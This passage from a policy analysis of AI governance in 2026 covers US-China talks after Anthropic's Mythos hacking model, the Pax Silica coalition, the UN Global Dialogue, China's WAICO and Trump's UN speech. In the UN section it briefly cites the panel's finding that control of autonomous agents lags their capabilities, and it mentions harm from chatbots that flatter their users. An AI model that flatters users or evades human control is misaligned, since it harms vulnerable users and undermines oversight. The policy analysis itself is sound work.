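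He favoured some regulation, in the form of updates to existing rules for particular sectors and uses. He said a lack of regulatory certainty and clarity was one of the main factors limiting the adoption of AI in the United States, and that this approach would let companies trust future rules to develop sensibly from current ones. This argument is more moderate than the one he made in the Security Council, since it implies that a lack of clear rules can also slow AI down.

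He also offered other countries strategic autonomy without full self-sufficiency, as the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) summarises it. A country would build on American technology and keep its sensitive data at home. This might suit a government that wants good AI quickly, but it would also leave that government dependent on American suppliers and exposed to changes in US export controls.

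The United States and China both endorsed the summit's joint declaration, along with more than 80 other countries and organisations. Kratsios's speech might have suggested that the United States would refuse to sign, as it had at the previous summit, in Paris in February 2025, where China signed. He spoke before the declaration came out, as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) noted. The declaration is not binding and relies on voluntary initiatives, many of them about access to AI, skills and economic growth.

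The United States could sign the declaration without changing its policy because the text set up no UN body and gave nobody authority over American companies. At the same summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries. The group, which does not include China, cooperates on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals.

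## The Beijing summit of May 2026

Three months after Kratsios rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi, Trump agreed with Xi in Beijing that their governments would hold talks about AI. The administration's position had shifted because it was worried about hacking, after an American company built a model that was unusually good at it, and not because it had warmed to international institutions.

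### Mythos and the change of mind in Washington

The model was Anthropic's Mythos, which had already found previously unknown software flaws when the company announced it on 7 April. Such flaws are programming mistakes that can let an outsider read files or take over the machine. An attacker has to find a flaw and then write code that exploits it, and breaking into a well-defended network usually requires chaining several exploits together. Few people can do this well. Mythos could do much of it quickly, according to *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, an article in the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs.

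The same ability helps defenders, who can look for flaws and repair them first. But repairs take time, so Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations. MacCarthy and Schonander note in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that these included no Chinese institutions, and that Anthropic turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent got involved early because banks were at risk. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* traces his concern partly to threats to the systems that move money between institutions. In April he and then Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's banks to an urgent meeting. Days later he described Mythos as a "step function change" in ability and put the American lead in AI at only three to six months, the Miami Herald reported.

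If he was right, Chinese developers could have a similar model before the end of the year. Most of them publish their models' weights, so criminal gangs could get it too. Anthropic's restrictions would have given the banks a few months. Washington could not impose similar restrictions on Chinese companies without Beijing's help. Geopolitechs adds a commercial motive, since Chinese companies would catch up sooner if only American ones had to wait for safety reviews.

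Beijing had its own reason to talk. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society recalls that the Chinese government first saw Mythos as hype or a pretext for shutting China out. It then began to worry that American companies would own a powerful hacking tool while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure stayed exposed to it.

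A Treasury official said on 24 April that AI would be on the summit's agenda. On 7 May reporters asked China's foreign ministry about a report that Bessent would lead the American side in new talks, and the ministry said it had "no information available at this time". On 10 May a senior American official said the White House wanted a "channel of communication" on AI but had not decided how formal it should be. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, said in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the earlier dialogue. He said they had not seemed interested, but that this had "all changed in the past few weeks".

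Bilateral talks can be reconciled with the administration's objections to the UN. Kratsios had attacked centralised control by international bodies. A dialogue between two governments involves no such control, and Washington can leave it at any time. The subject was also narrower. Kratsios had dismissed existential risk as ideology, but an official could agree with him and still want to keep hacking tools away from criminals.

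### What each government announced

Trump and Xi met on 14 and 15 May. On the first day, Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". He said they would set up a protocol of best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", but did not say what the practices would be. He added that the government must not stifle innovation and that American companies had cooperated voluntarily so far. CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) described the two countries as having unveiled a protocol, but Bessent was speaking of the future, and neither government published a text.

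Trump was vaguer about guardrails than Bessent. In a Fox News interview quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, he said he and Xi had discussed guardrails and that he wanted some, but he found it "a little hard" to set them up while the two countries were competing. Bessent evidently meant barriers against misuse by outsiders. Trump's doubt makes more sense if he meant limits on what the two countries themselves build, since keeping hackers away from a model would not slow its developer much.

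On 17 May the White House published its fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). It does not mention AI, chips, a protocol or a dialogue. It calls two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, the "cornerstone" of the agreement, and lists an initial Chinese purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft, purchases of farm goods worth at least $17 billion a year, and promises on rare earths. The Board of Trade will deal with "non-sensitive goods", which presumably excludes the most advanced AI chips.

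China announced the agreement on 19 May, in answer to a question at a press briefing. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. He gave no date or agenda. On the same day in Paris, Bessent said the AI protocol was one of the summit's most important achievements, along with the arrangements on trade and investment. He expected consultations to begin within four to eight weeks, according to the Miami Herald's *US not in a hurry to extend China trade truce, Bessent says* (2026).

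Both governments had therefore confirmed only that they would talk. Bessent was the only source for the protocol and its purpose. The omission of AI from the fact sheet is weak evidence that the White House was reluctant, because it wrote the document for workers, farmers and industry and also left out Taiwan, which Xi had called the most important issue between the two countries. Still, the fact sheet was the administration's main written record of the summit, and it contained no commitment on AI.

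Bessent's aim would also be much harder to achieve for open-weight models than for closed ones. The developer of a closed model such as Mythos can vet its customers, refuse dangerous requests and guard the weights against theft, but nobody can do any of this reliably once a developer has published the weights. In Paris, Bessent named Mythos alongside tools from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its weights. Taken literally, his protocol would require China to restrict open-weight models. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see such pressure as a backdoor way to hold back its AI industry, and point out that the United States does not restrict its own open models.

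### Bessent's argument from the American lead

Bessent told CNBC that the two sides could have "wholesome discussions" because "we are in the lead", and doubted that they would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that he also wanted to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". This is close to Kratsios's plan for other countries to build on American technology. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (aisafetychina) quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who wrote that China would not accept a place in a compliance framework that the United States alone had defined.

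The US lead can't fully explain the talks, because the United States was also ahead in 2024, when the Geneva meeting achieved little. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, points to a change in China. Since then, Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and an Anthropic co-founder said its results were similar to his company's. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers hold nearly the opposite of Bessent's theory. They think Washington seeks negotiations when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when it is large. Bessent's own estimate of a three-to-six-month lead fits their theory at least as well as his.

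The disagreement matters for export controls because restricting chips helps the talks if China is willing to negotiate because of the American lead. McGuire, the former National Security Council official, therefore wants to pair a dialogue with tighter controls. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, objects that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes makes technical discussion harder. The news site Domino Theory reported that the journalist Sebastian Mallaby would consider loosening controls in return for a safety pact. Singer rejects any exchange of chips for safety.

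The two governments mostly avoided discussing chip controls in Beijing. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the controls were "not a major topic", while Trump first told reporters that chips had not come up and then said they had, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

### New institutions or a useful ambiguity

In the DigiChina collection, the sociologist Junmin Wang saw the launch of "institution-building efforts to address mutual vulnerabilities" as one of the summit's profound achievements. Wang argued that regular negotiations might keep the two governments from surprising each other, even if they did not create trust. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, Liu (2026) instead found "a mutually useful ambiguity". Both governments endorsed "strategic stability" but meant different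 things by it, and Washington could advertise deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine.

Wang wrote about the trade and investment boards, and Liu about the summit as a whole. Liu listed AI among the hardest questions, which the Board of Trade seemed to leave "outside the room". But both arguments also apply to the AI dialogue. A criminal gang could use the same model against a bank in New York or Shanghai, so the two countries share a vulnerability. Triolo, in the same collection, called for crisis channels and suggested that Washington consider including China in defensive uses of such models.

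The ambiguity also allowed the Trump administration to present the talks as a measure against criminals that required no new regulation at home, while Beijing could present them as two leading AI powers working together to improve governance, and so as recognition of China's standing.

In May the evidence favoured Liu's reading, at least for AI. The boards had names and a rough division of work, but the AI dialogue had no published agenda or start date. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* found little sign of progress on the core disputes over AI. American senators disagreed about the plan, though not along party lines. Semafor reported that James Lankford, a Republican, supported it, while Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, feared it would lead to intellectual property theft.

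### Why the Treasury led

The AI dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations that Bessent was already running with Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Fudan University reports that David Sacks, who had led AI policy at the White House, gave up that post in March. In June, Bessent called himself "one of the point people on our AI policy" and the point person on economic relations with China, in remarks reproduced by Senator Banks's office (2026).

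No technical agency was well placed to compete with him. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the government, but it has no power to regulate. In April the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. The National Security Agency has both expertise and influence, but Asia Society doubts that an intelligence agency belongs in the first stages of talks with China. The Energy Department has done narrower work, testing models for nuclear risks in classified facilities.

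Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap" because the people who understand the models well enough to evaluate them are not the people with power. It finds a similar gap in China and expects that presidential support without capable agencies will produce "a channel, not a process".

With the Treasury in charge, the talks are likely to prioritize attacks on banks and payment systems. The Treasury has less reason to prioritize biological weapons or loss of control of AI, and Bessent's small staff would need experts from other agencies to discuss them. His advantage is direct access to Trump and to He. But Bessent and He also negotiate over tariffs and minerals, so a trade dispute could hold up the AI talks, or one side could offer promises on safety in exchange for concessions on chips.

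The choice of Chinese ministry matters as well. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, considers He the most logical counterpart for Bessent. Below He, the candidates have different strengths:

| Chinese body | Best suited to discuss | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Mandatory tests and standards for frontier models | Little experience of technical talks with foreign officials |
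| National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency | AI policy as a whole | Its role in coordinating AI policy is informal and hard to assess |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Where the science is heading and its long-term effects | Mostly indirect influence on AI rules |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | International governance | Little technical capacity or authority over other ministries |

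Sheehan also mentions the finance ministry. It does little work on AI, but one of its vice ministers, Liao Min, reportedly helped Bessent set up the dialogue before the summit.

### Delay over the summer

Bessent's four to eight weeks ran out in mid-July without any talks. Later that month, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the two governments were planning to meet in September, before Xi's visit to the United States. Bessent would lead the American delegation, but Beijing needed about another month to decide which ministries to send. Beijing wanted technical talks instead of political ones, a change from Geneva, where Americans had complained that China sent diplomats and generalists. But there were rumours that it might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, which would have made the first meeting more political.

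American experts disagreed about how much to attempt. McGuire wanted agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander thought even shared red lines were premature. They proposed regular exchanges on how to test models and reduce risks, under which neither side would make its actions conditional on the other's.

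Meanwhile, the US government was exploring limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most capable models. The Chinese limits could have served part of Bessent's purpose without any agreement, because they would have made those models harder for foreign criminals to obtain.

At the end of July, Bessent and Greer held a video call of more than an hour with He to prepare for Xi's visit. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) presented the call as groundwork for trade deals. As the September summit approached, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, still found details of the AI dialogue scant. Chinese state media had recently accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

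## Summer 2026: the American, UN and Chinese plans for cooperation on AI

While the US and China were still arranging their own talks, each was recruiting other countries to its own plan for cooperation on AI. The State Department hosted its partners in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. Both governments attended the first UN Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and China founded an organisation in Shanghai on 16 July. The American, UN and Chinese plans differ a good deal over who may join and whose technology the members would use, but none of them limits what an American or Chinese company may build.

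### The American coalition and "innovation sovereignty"

The American plan centers on Pax Silica, the group on AI supply chains that India had joined in February. According to the Hudson Institute (2026), it began in December 2025, when Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed a declaration with representatives of Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes the aim as reducing global dependence on China. Ten partners joined at the June summit, including Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina, Kazakhstan and the European Union. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories, with the EU as one. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

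At the same summit Helberg presented the Declaration on AI Opportunity, which the United States and 34 other governments signed. A government could sign it without belonging to Pax Silica. The signers included Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Helberg told the summit governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and not mainly through restriction. He criticised "digital sovereignty", the belief that a country should build and control every layer of its technology at home. He proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead, which he defined as the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. A country would specialise in what it does well and rely on trusted partners for the rest.

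This suits countries that already make something the others need, such as the Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML. A country with no such speciality would mostly buy from the others. But specialising exposes a country to its partners' demands. According to Asia Times (2026), the United States barred ASML in 2019 from selling its most advanced type of machine to China.

The declaration, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), commits its signers to very little. In it, they "support", "aim", "plan", "seek" and "intend". They favour "pro-innovation regulation", plan joint research on energy and critical minerals, and will explore jointly exporting an "AI stack" (the hardware, networks and models that make up a working AI system). The text has no deadlines, budget or procedure for dealing with a signer that acts against it. In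 *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026), the ministry described the signers as affirming a "shared understanding".

The news service MLex went further in *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (MLex, 2026), writing that the signers commit to pro-growth policies "over strict regulations". The statement does not rank one above the other. Its wording is also weaker than the wording Helberg used to describe a similar US-India statement in February. Lokmat Times quoted him as saying that both countries "pledge to adopt and mainstream" rules that advance innovation. The June signers only "support the adoption" of such policies, which probably made it easier for more governments to sign. Membership evidently does not require a government to deregulate, since the EU joined Pax Silica while keeping its AI Act, a binding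 law whose transparency rules took effect on 2 August.

The declaration does not mention frontier models, dangerous capabilities or loss of control. The signers want AI systems to be "secure and trusted", but they do not define either word or propose a test for it. A government could sign the declaration and still either pass a strict safety law or do nothing about safety.

On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three Pax Silica agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The winners will build a digital platform that certifies where chips and minerals come from and speeds them through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama. The platform could help trusted suppliers and make smuggling harder, but it would not affect the safety of AI models.

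### Two days in Geneva

At the Washington summit, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau called for an end to "the myth of AI global governance" developing in the UN or in China's planned organisation. Less than two weeks later, an American official spoke at the UN's meeting on global AI governance, as did officials from countries that had just joined Landau's coalition, Pax Silica. One of the meeting's two co-chairs, Egriselda López, is the UN ambassador of El Salvador, which had joined Pax Silica in June.

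Any of the 193 UN members could attend. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives the co-chairs' count of delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (EEAS, 2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, reports more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. The co-chairs' count is probably better because they ran the meeting. Both country totals are well above the 121 governments that took part in February's vote on the UN Scientific Panel.

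The panel had published its first, preliminary report a week earlier. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who had addressed the Security Council in September, and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel found that AI agents' capacity for software work is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling these agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, lag behind. At that rate, this capacity would grow roughly three- to sixfold before the Dialogue meets again in May 2027.

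The panel also said that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, most of them voluntary and company-level, and found no robust way to evaluate autonomous agents. The panel documented harms that have already happened, including sexual deepfakes and severe mental health problems linked to chatbots that flatter their users.

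Forty experts from every UN region, two of them American, reported the lag as a finding. None of this proves that a catastrophe is likely, but their report makes it harder to treat the problem of control as an ideological fixation, which is how Kratsios had treated existential risk in the Security Council.

Organisers of the Geneva meeting received more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

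The co-chairs' account of the common ground reflects the governments' order. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise, provided that countries weigh opportunities against risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit, so these need sustained investment.
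- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

The points do not include frontier models or loss of control, although safe AI and human oversight were both on the agenda. The summary is not binding, but the American government would dispute only the last point, and perhaps only part of that, because it objects to central control, not to international meetings.

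Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House office that Kratsios directs, spoke for the United States. She stressed AI adoption, economic growth and uses that preserve liberty. Citing Reuters, TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that Washington also argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. These were the administration's usual views, but her presence was a small change. The United States had stayed away when the UN launched the Dialogue the previous September, and in February it had voted against appointing the panel whose report was now under discussion.

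China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke in the session on gaps between countries. According to the summary in *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), he wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with a focus on capacity-building. He defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without being "coerced into taking sides". Helberg had argued against digital sovereignty, but he meant something different by the term. Like Helberg's position, Jia's definition does not require a country to build its own technology. It protects a government that wants to buy from China, while Helberg's position encourages governments to buy from the United States and its partners.

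Chinese delegates also presented their country's cheap open-weight models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries. Jia invited governments to Shanghai, where Xi announced new training places eleven days later. In a less noticed proposal at a UN technology summit in Geneva that same week, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, asked organisations around the world to pool their tests and benchmarks for foundation models, the large general models behind most current AI products. Benchmarks can measure usefulness as well as danger, so how much this helps safety depends on which tests the participants share.

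Chatham House thinks the UN process can't compete with the American and Chinese coalitions. It sees more promise in a proposal from Geneva called the "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing efforts and make national rules easier to combine. Costa Rica suggested a minimum level of compatibility by 2027, and Chatham House proposes reaching it through shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that other countries can use. This technical work would not slow a frontier developer, but it could be useful to Washington and Beijing later, because they would need to agree on what counts as an AI incident before warning each other about one.

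### The organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, together with a thirteen-point plan for governing AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement a year later, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Some reports, including the one in Asia Times, give a figure of 28, which excludes China.

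Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to at least 37. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026) records the signatures of Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Cuba and Serbia, but no member of the G7 group of rich democracies. Speakers at an expert discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that few African countries had taken part. TNW, drawing on Reuters, contradicts the speakers, reporting that the founders include ten African and twelve Asian countries.

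WAICO is independent of the UN, although Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling it a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023. The founding agreement commits WAICO to international cooperation and global governance of AI, and to AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. The RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

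Much less is public about how WAICO will work. Its headquarters is in Shanghai, and Caixin Global (2026) reported that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office. Official accounts of the agreement do not describe a council, a voting rule or a budget. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, the researcher Veronika Blablová says that little is known about how WAICO works or is funded. She thinks that for now it mostly brings together AI projects that China already runs with individual countries.

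These gaps make it harder to judge what members have agreed to. An agreement that founds an international organisation is a treaty, so members probably accept some duties towards the organisation and may have to help pay for it. There is no sign that they must change their own AI laws or accept checks on their companies.

The evidence on safety is just as thin. A Chinese research institute quoted in China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* claims that WAICO will run a development fund, coordinate how members classify the risks of large models and respond jointly to cross-border AI attacks. That would give it a real safety function. But the institute was comparing Chinese and American governance in China's favour, and neither the foreign ministry nor Xi mentioned these tasks at the launch.

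The host of the Shanghai conference issued a chair's statement that discussed risk in more detail. Yao (2026), in *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*, reports that it called for "necessary guardrails" on large models and AI agents: clear limits on what they may decide and do, ways to trace their actions, and alerts about risks. The statement also described WAICO as open to all countries. A chair's statement records the host's view of what the meeting stood for, so these limits do not bind WAICO's members, and the host did not make WAICO responsible for enforcing them.

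In his speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and for measures to "forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identifies this as his first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI. She doubts that it shows he shares safety researchers' concern that advanced systems may pursue goals their makers did not intend. "Control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

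Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a modest but real shift. She argues that officials could treat the dangers of the most capable models as remote when Chinese models were far behind, but that now Chinese models are approaching the frontier, a government that wants to lead has to engage with worries that other countries share. Her explanation would also account for the timing, since the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its powerful Kimi K3 model during the conference.

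Xi also warned against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint about American export controls. His demands for safety were therefore compatible with wider access to chips. He did not offer to limit any Chinese model.

| | Pax Silica and the AI declaration | UN Global Dialogue | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Countries that Washington treats as trusted partners | All UN members, with companies, academics and civil society | All countries, according to the Shanghai chair's statement |
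| Size by August 2026 | 24 in Pax Silica, 35 signers of the declaration | 163 national delegations | At least 37 signers |
| What it binds members to | Nothing legally | Nothing | A founding treaty, with no known duty to change AI laws |
| Frontier risk | No mention | In the panel's report, but not in the co-chairs' common ground | A general aim of safe AI, with no confirmed testing or reporting role |
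| Known funding | State Department grants for a shipping platform | Existing UN resources and donations | None made public |

### Access for poorer countries or influence for the sponsor

Supporters see WAICO as a way for poorer countries to share in a technology that two countries dominate. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years, AI centres run with regional groups such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, went further and asked for access to advanced models and computing power. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, points out that most countries have no frontier laboratories and that such offers matter more to them.

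The training pledge is small by comparison, at 1,000 places a year for all developing countries together. It also comes from the Chinese government rather than WAICO, so Beijing could have made it without founding the organisation. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought China had done more to build capacity by releasing open-weight models than through diplomacy.

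Critics see those same models as a source of influence. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls WAICO a pathway for "pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack". Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues in the CEIAS collection that an institution that trains officials and sets standards gradually shapes what governments regard as good practice, and that China would use WAICO to make state control of information look normal. Blablová expects a more modest benefit for Beijing, a standing group of countries that support its positions at the UN.

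Both readings can be true of the same organisation, because a country that accepts useful help often becomes dependent on whoever provides it. One way to judge a member's dependence is to ask what it could still do after falling out with its sponsor. A government that has downloaded an open-weight Chinese model can keep running it without Beijing's permission, but it would lose access to later versions, training and any Chinese cloud services. Changing supplier would also be expensive if its technical standards came from Shanghai.

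Chinese models may not stay open, either. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, notes in the CEIAS collection that companies can't charge much for a model that anyone can download. Schaefer adds that the cost of training and the danger of releasing powerful models push Chinese companies towards closing them. Chinese authorities were already discussing limits on foreign access that summer. If the best Chinese models became closed, WAICO's members would depend on Beijing much as users of American models depend on Washington.

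By the same test, the American coalition offers its partners less independence over models but more to gain in hardware. Most leading American models are closed, so foreign users can lose access to them overnight. This happened in June, when the US government blocked non-US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models. Tanner and colleagues report that afterwards many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about access. But the coalition includes several of the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines, technology that China is still trying to match.

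The United States is at least as open as China about seeking influence. Its officials say that Pax Silica should reduce dependence on a rival, and the signers of the June declaration will explore jointly exporting AI systems to other countries. Helberg's offer is aimed mainly at countries with companies, capital or minerals to contribute. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* (Bean) records criticism that the group is unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan, and some described WAICO as an exercise in optics.

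Neither the United States nor China has so far forced its partners to choose between the two groups. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, and President Tokayev then gave a speech in Shanghai praising China's leadership. Belonging to both may become harder if the groups adopt incompatible technical standards, particularly for AI agents, which have to interact across borders.

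Of the three, only the UN Global Dialogue includes both the United States and China, and it has no power over either. Even if WAICO is open to every country, Washington is unlikely to join an organisation that Landau dismissed before it existed. Pax Silica is partly intended to do without China. The participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion therefore expected little of substance from the UN General Assembly in September unless the two governments first cooperated on a specific problem, such as responding to the misuse of an open-weight model.

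## The General Assembly and the Security Council in autumn 2026

World leaders raised AI in 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026. Four years earlier only five delegations had done so, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Trump rejected international control of AI in his speech on 22 September. The American and Chinese governments set out nearly opposite positions the next day, at a Security Council meeting on the dangers of frontier models.

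### Trump's speech of 22 September

Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Kovac (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*. He said AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution and he would not stifle its growth. He also said the United States was leading China "by a lot", according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026).

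In April, Bessent had estimated the American lead at only three to six months. Trump's refusal to slow down makes more sense under that estimate than under Trump's own, because a country that is far ahead can slow down somewhat and still stay ahead.

Much of Trump's case rested on a comparison with climate change. He said the people warning that AI would kill everyone were the same people who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) traces the 12-year figure to a 2018 UN report. That report found that the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by almost half by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius, but it did not predict that everyone would be dead by then.

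Some of the most prominent warnings about AI in September came from the companies building it. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators complete access. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the fears overblown, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. Trump replied on social media that the threat was a "hoax" and that the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a high IQ.

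Trump said the United States would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice and that law enforcement would rein in the industry if necessary, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

The Justice Department is an unusual choice to oversee a new technology. It enforces existing federal laws, mostly by investigating and prosecuting people after they have done harm. No federal law requires developers to test a frontier model before release or to report a near miss, so the department can't demand either. Laws against fraud and hacking work well enough against criminals who use AI, but are harder to apply when an AI agent causes harm that nobody intended, because federal hacking law generally requires that someone gained access knowingly or intentionally. The department had also spent much of the year opposing AI rules through the task force it created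 to sue states over their AI laws.

Trump's approach gives him a lot of discretion. When he replied to Amodei's essay, he named Amodei and reminded AI companies that his administration already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over them. Without a law to read in advance, a company can't easily predict when a president will decide that it needs reining in. Kratsios had complained in New Delhi that regulatory uncertainty was slowing AI adoption, and this kind of oversight would add to the problem.

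Trump also introduced the new official name, "super intelligence", in the speech. He said that "artificial" made the technology sound fake when it was amazing, but added that "we have to be careful". A few days earlier he had asked his social media followers to choose between "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence. Borenstein noted that the leaders who spoke after Trump kept saying "artificial intelligence".

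### Guterres's risk framework

Less than an hour before Trump spoke, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in his farewell address to world leaders that humans were handing power to machines, and gave rogue AI agents and autonomous weapons as examples. He asked the countries that lead in AI to share information on emerging safety risks and proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, Xinhua reported. He also wanted governments to create the conditions for what he called the "responsible pacing of AI".

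A risk management framework is normally a procedure in which an organisation works out what could go wrong, estimates how likely and serious each failure would be, decides what to do about it, and keeps checking. The US standards institute, NIST, published a voluntary framework of this kind for AI in 2023, and China has one too. A multilateral version could be modest. For example, it might help countries describe the same danger in the same terms, so that one government could understand another's test results. It would not have to give the UN any authority over developers.

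Pacing is more ambitious, because someone has to judge when development is moving too fast and be able to slow it down. Trump's phrase "globalist scheme" does not distinguish between the two proposals. An American official could, without contradiction, oppose a UN body that sets the pace of AI research but accept a shared method for describing risks.

Days before the session opened, Guterres had named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as existential threats. The grouping reflects his own priorities, but it probably helped Trump dismiss AI and climate warnings together. Guterres also had little time left to promote his framework, since his term ends in December 2026. A secretary-general can only propose rules, not adopt them.

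### The Security Council takes up frontier models

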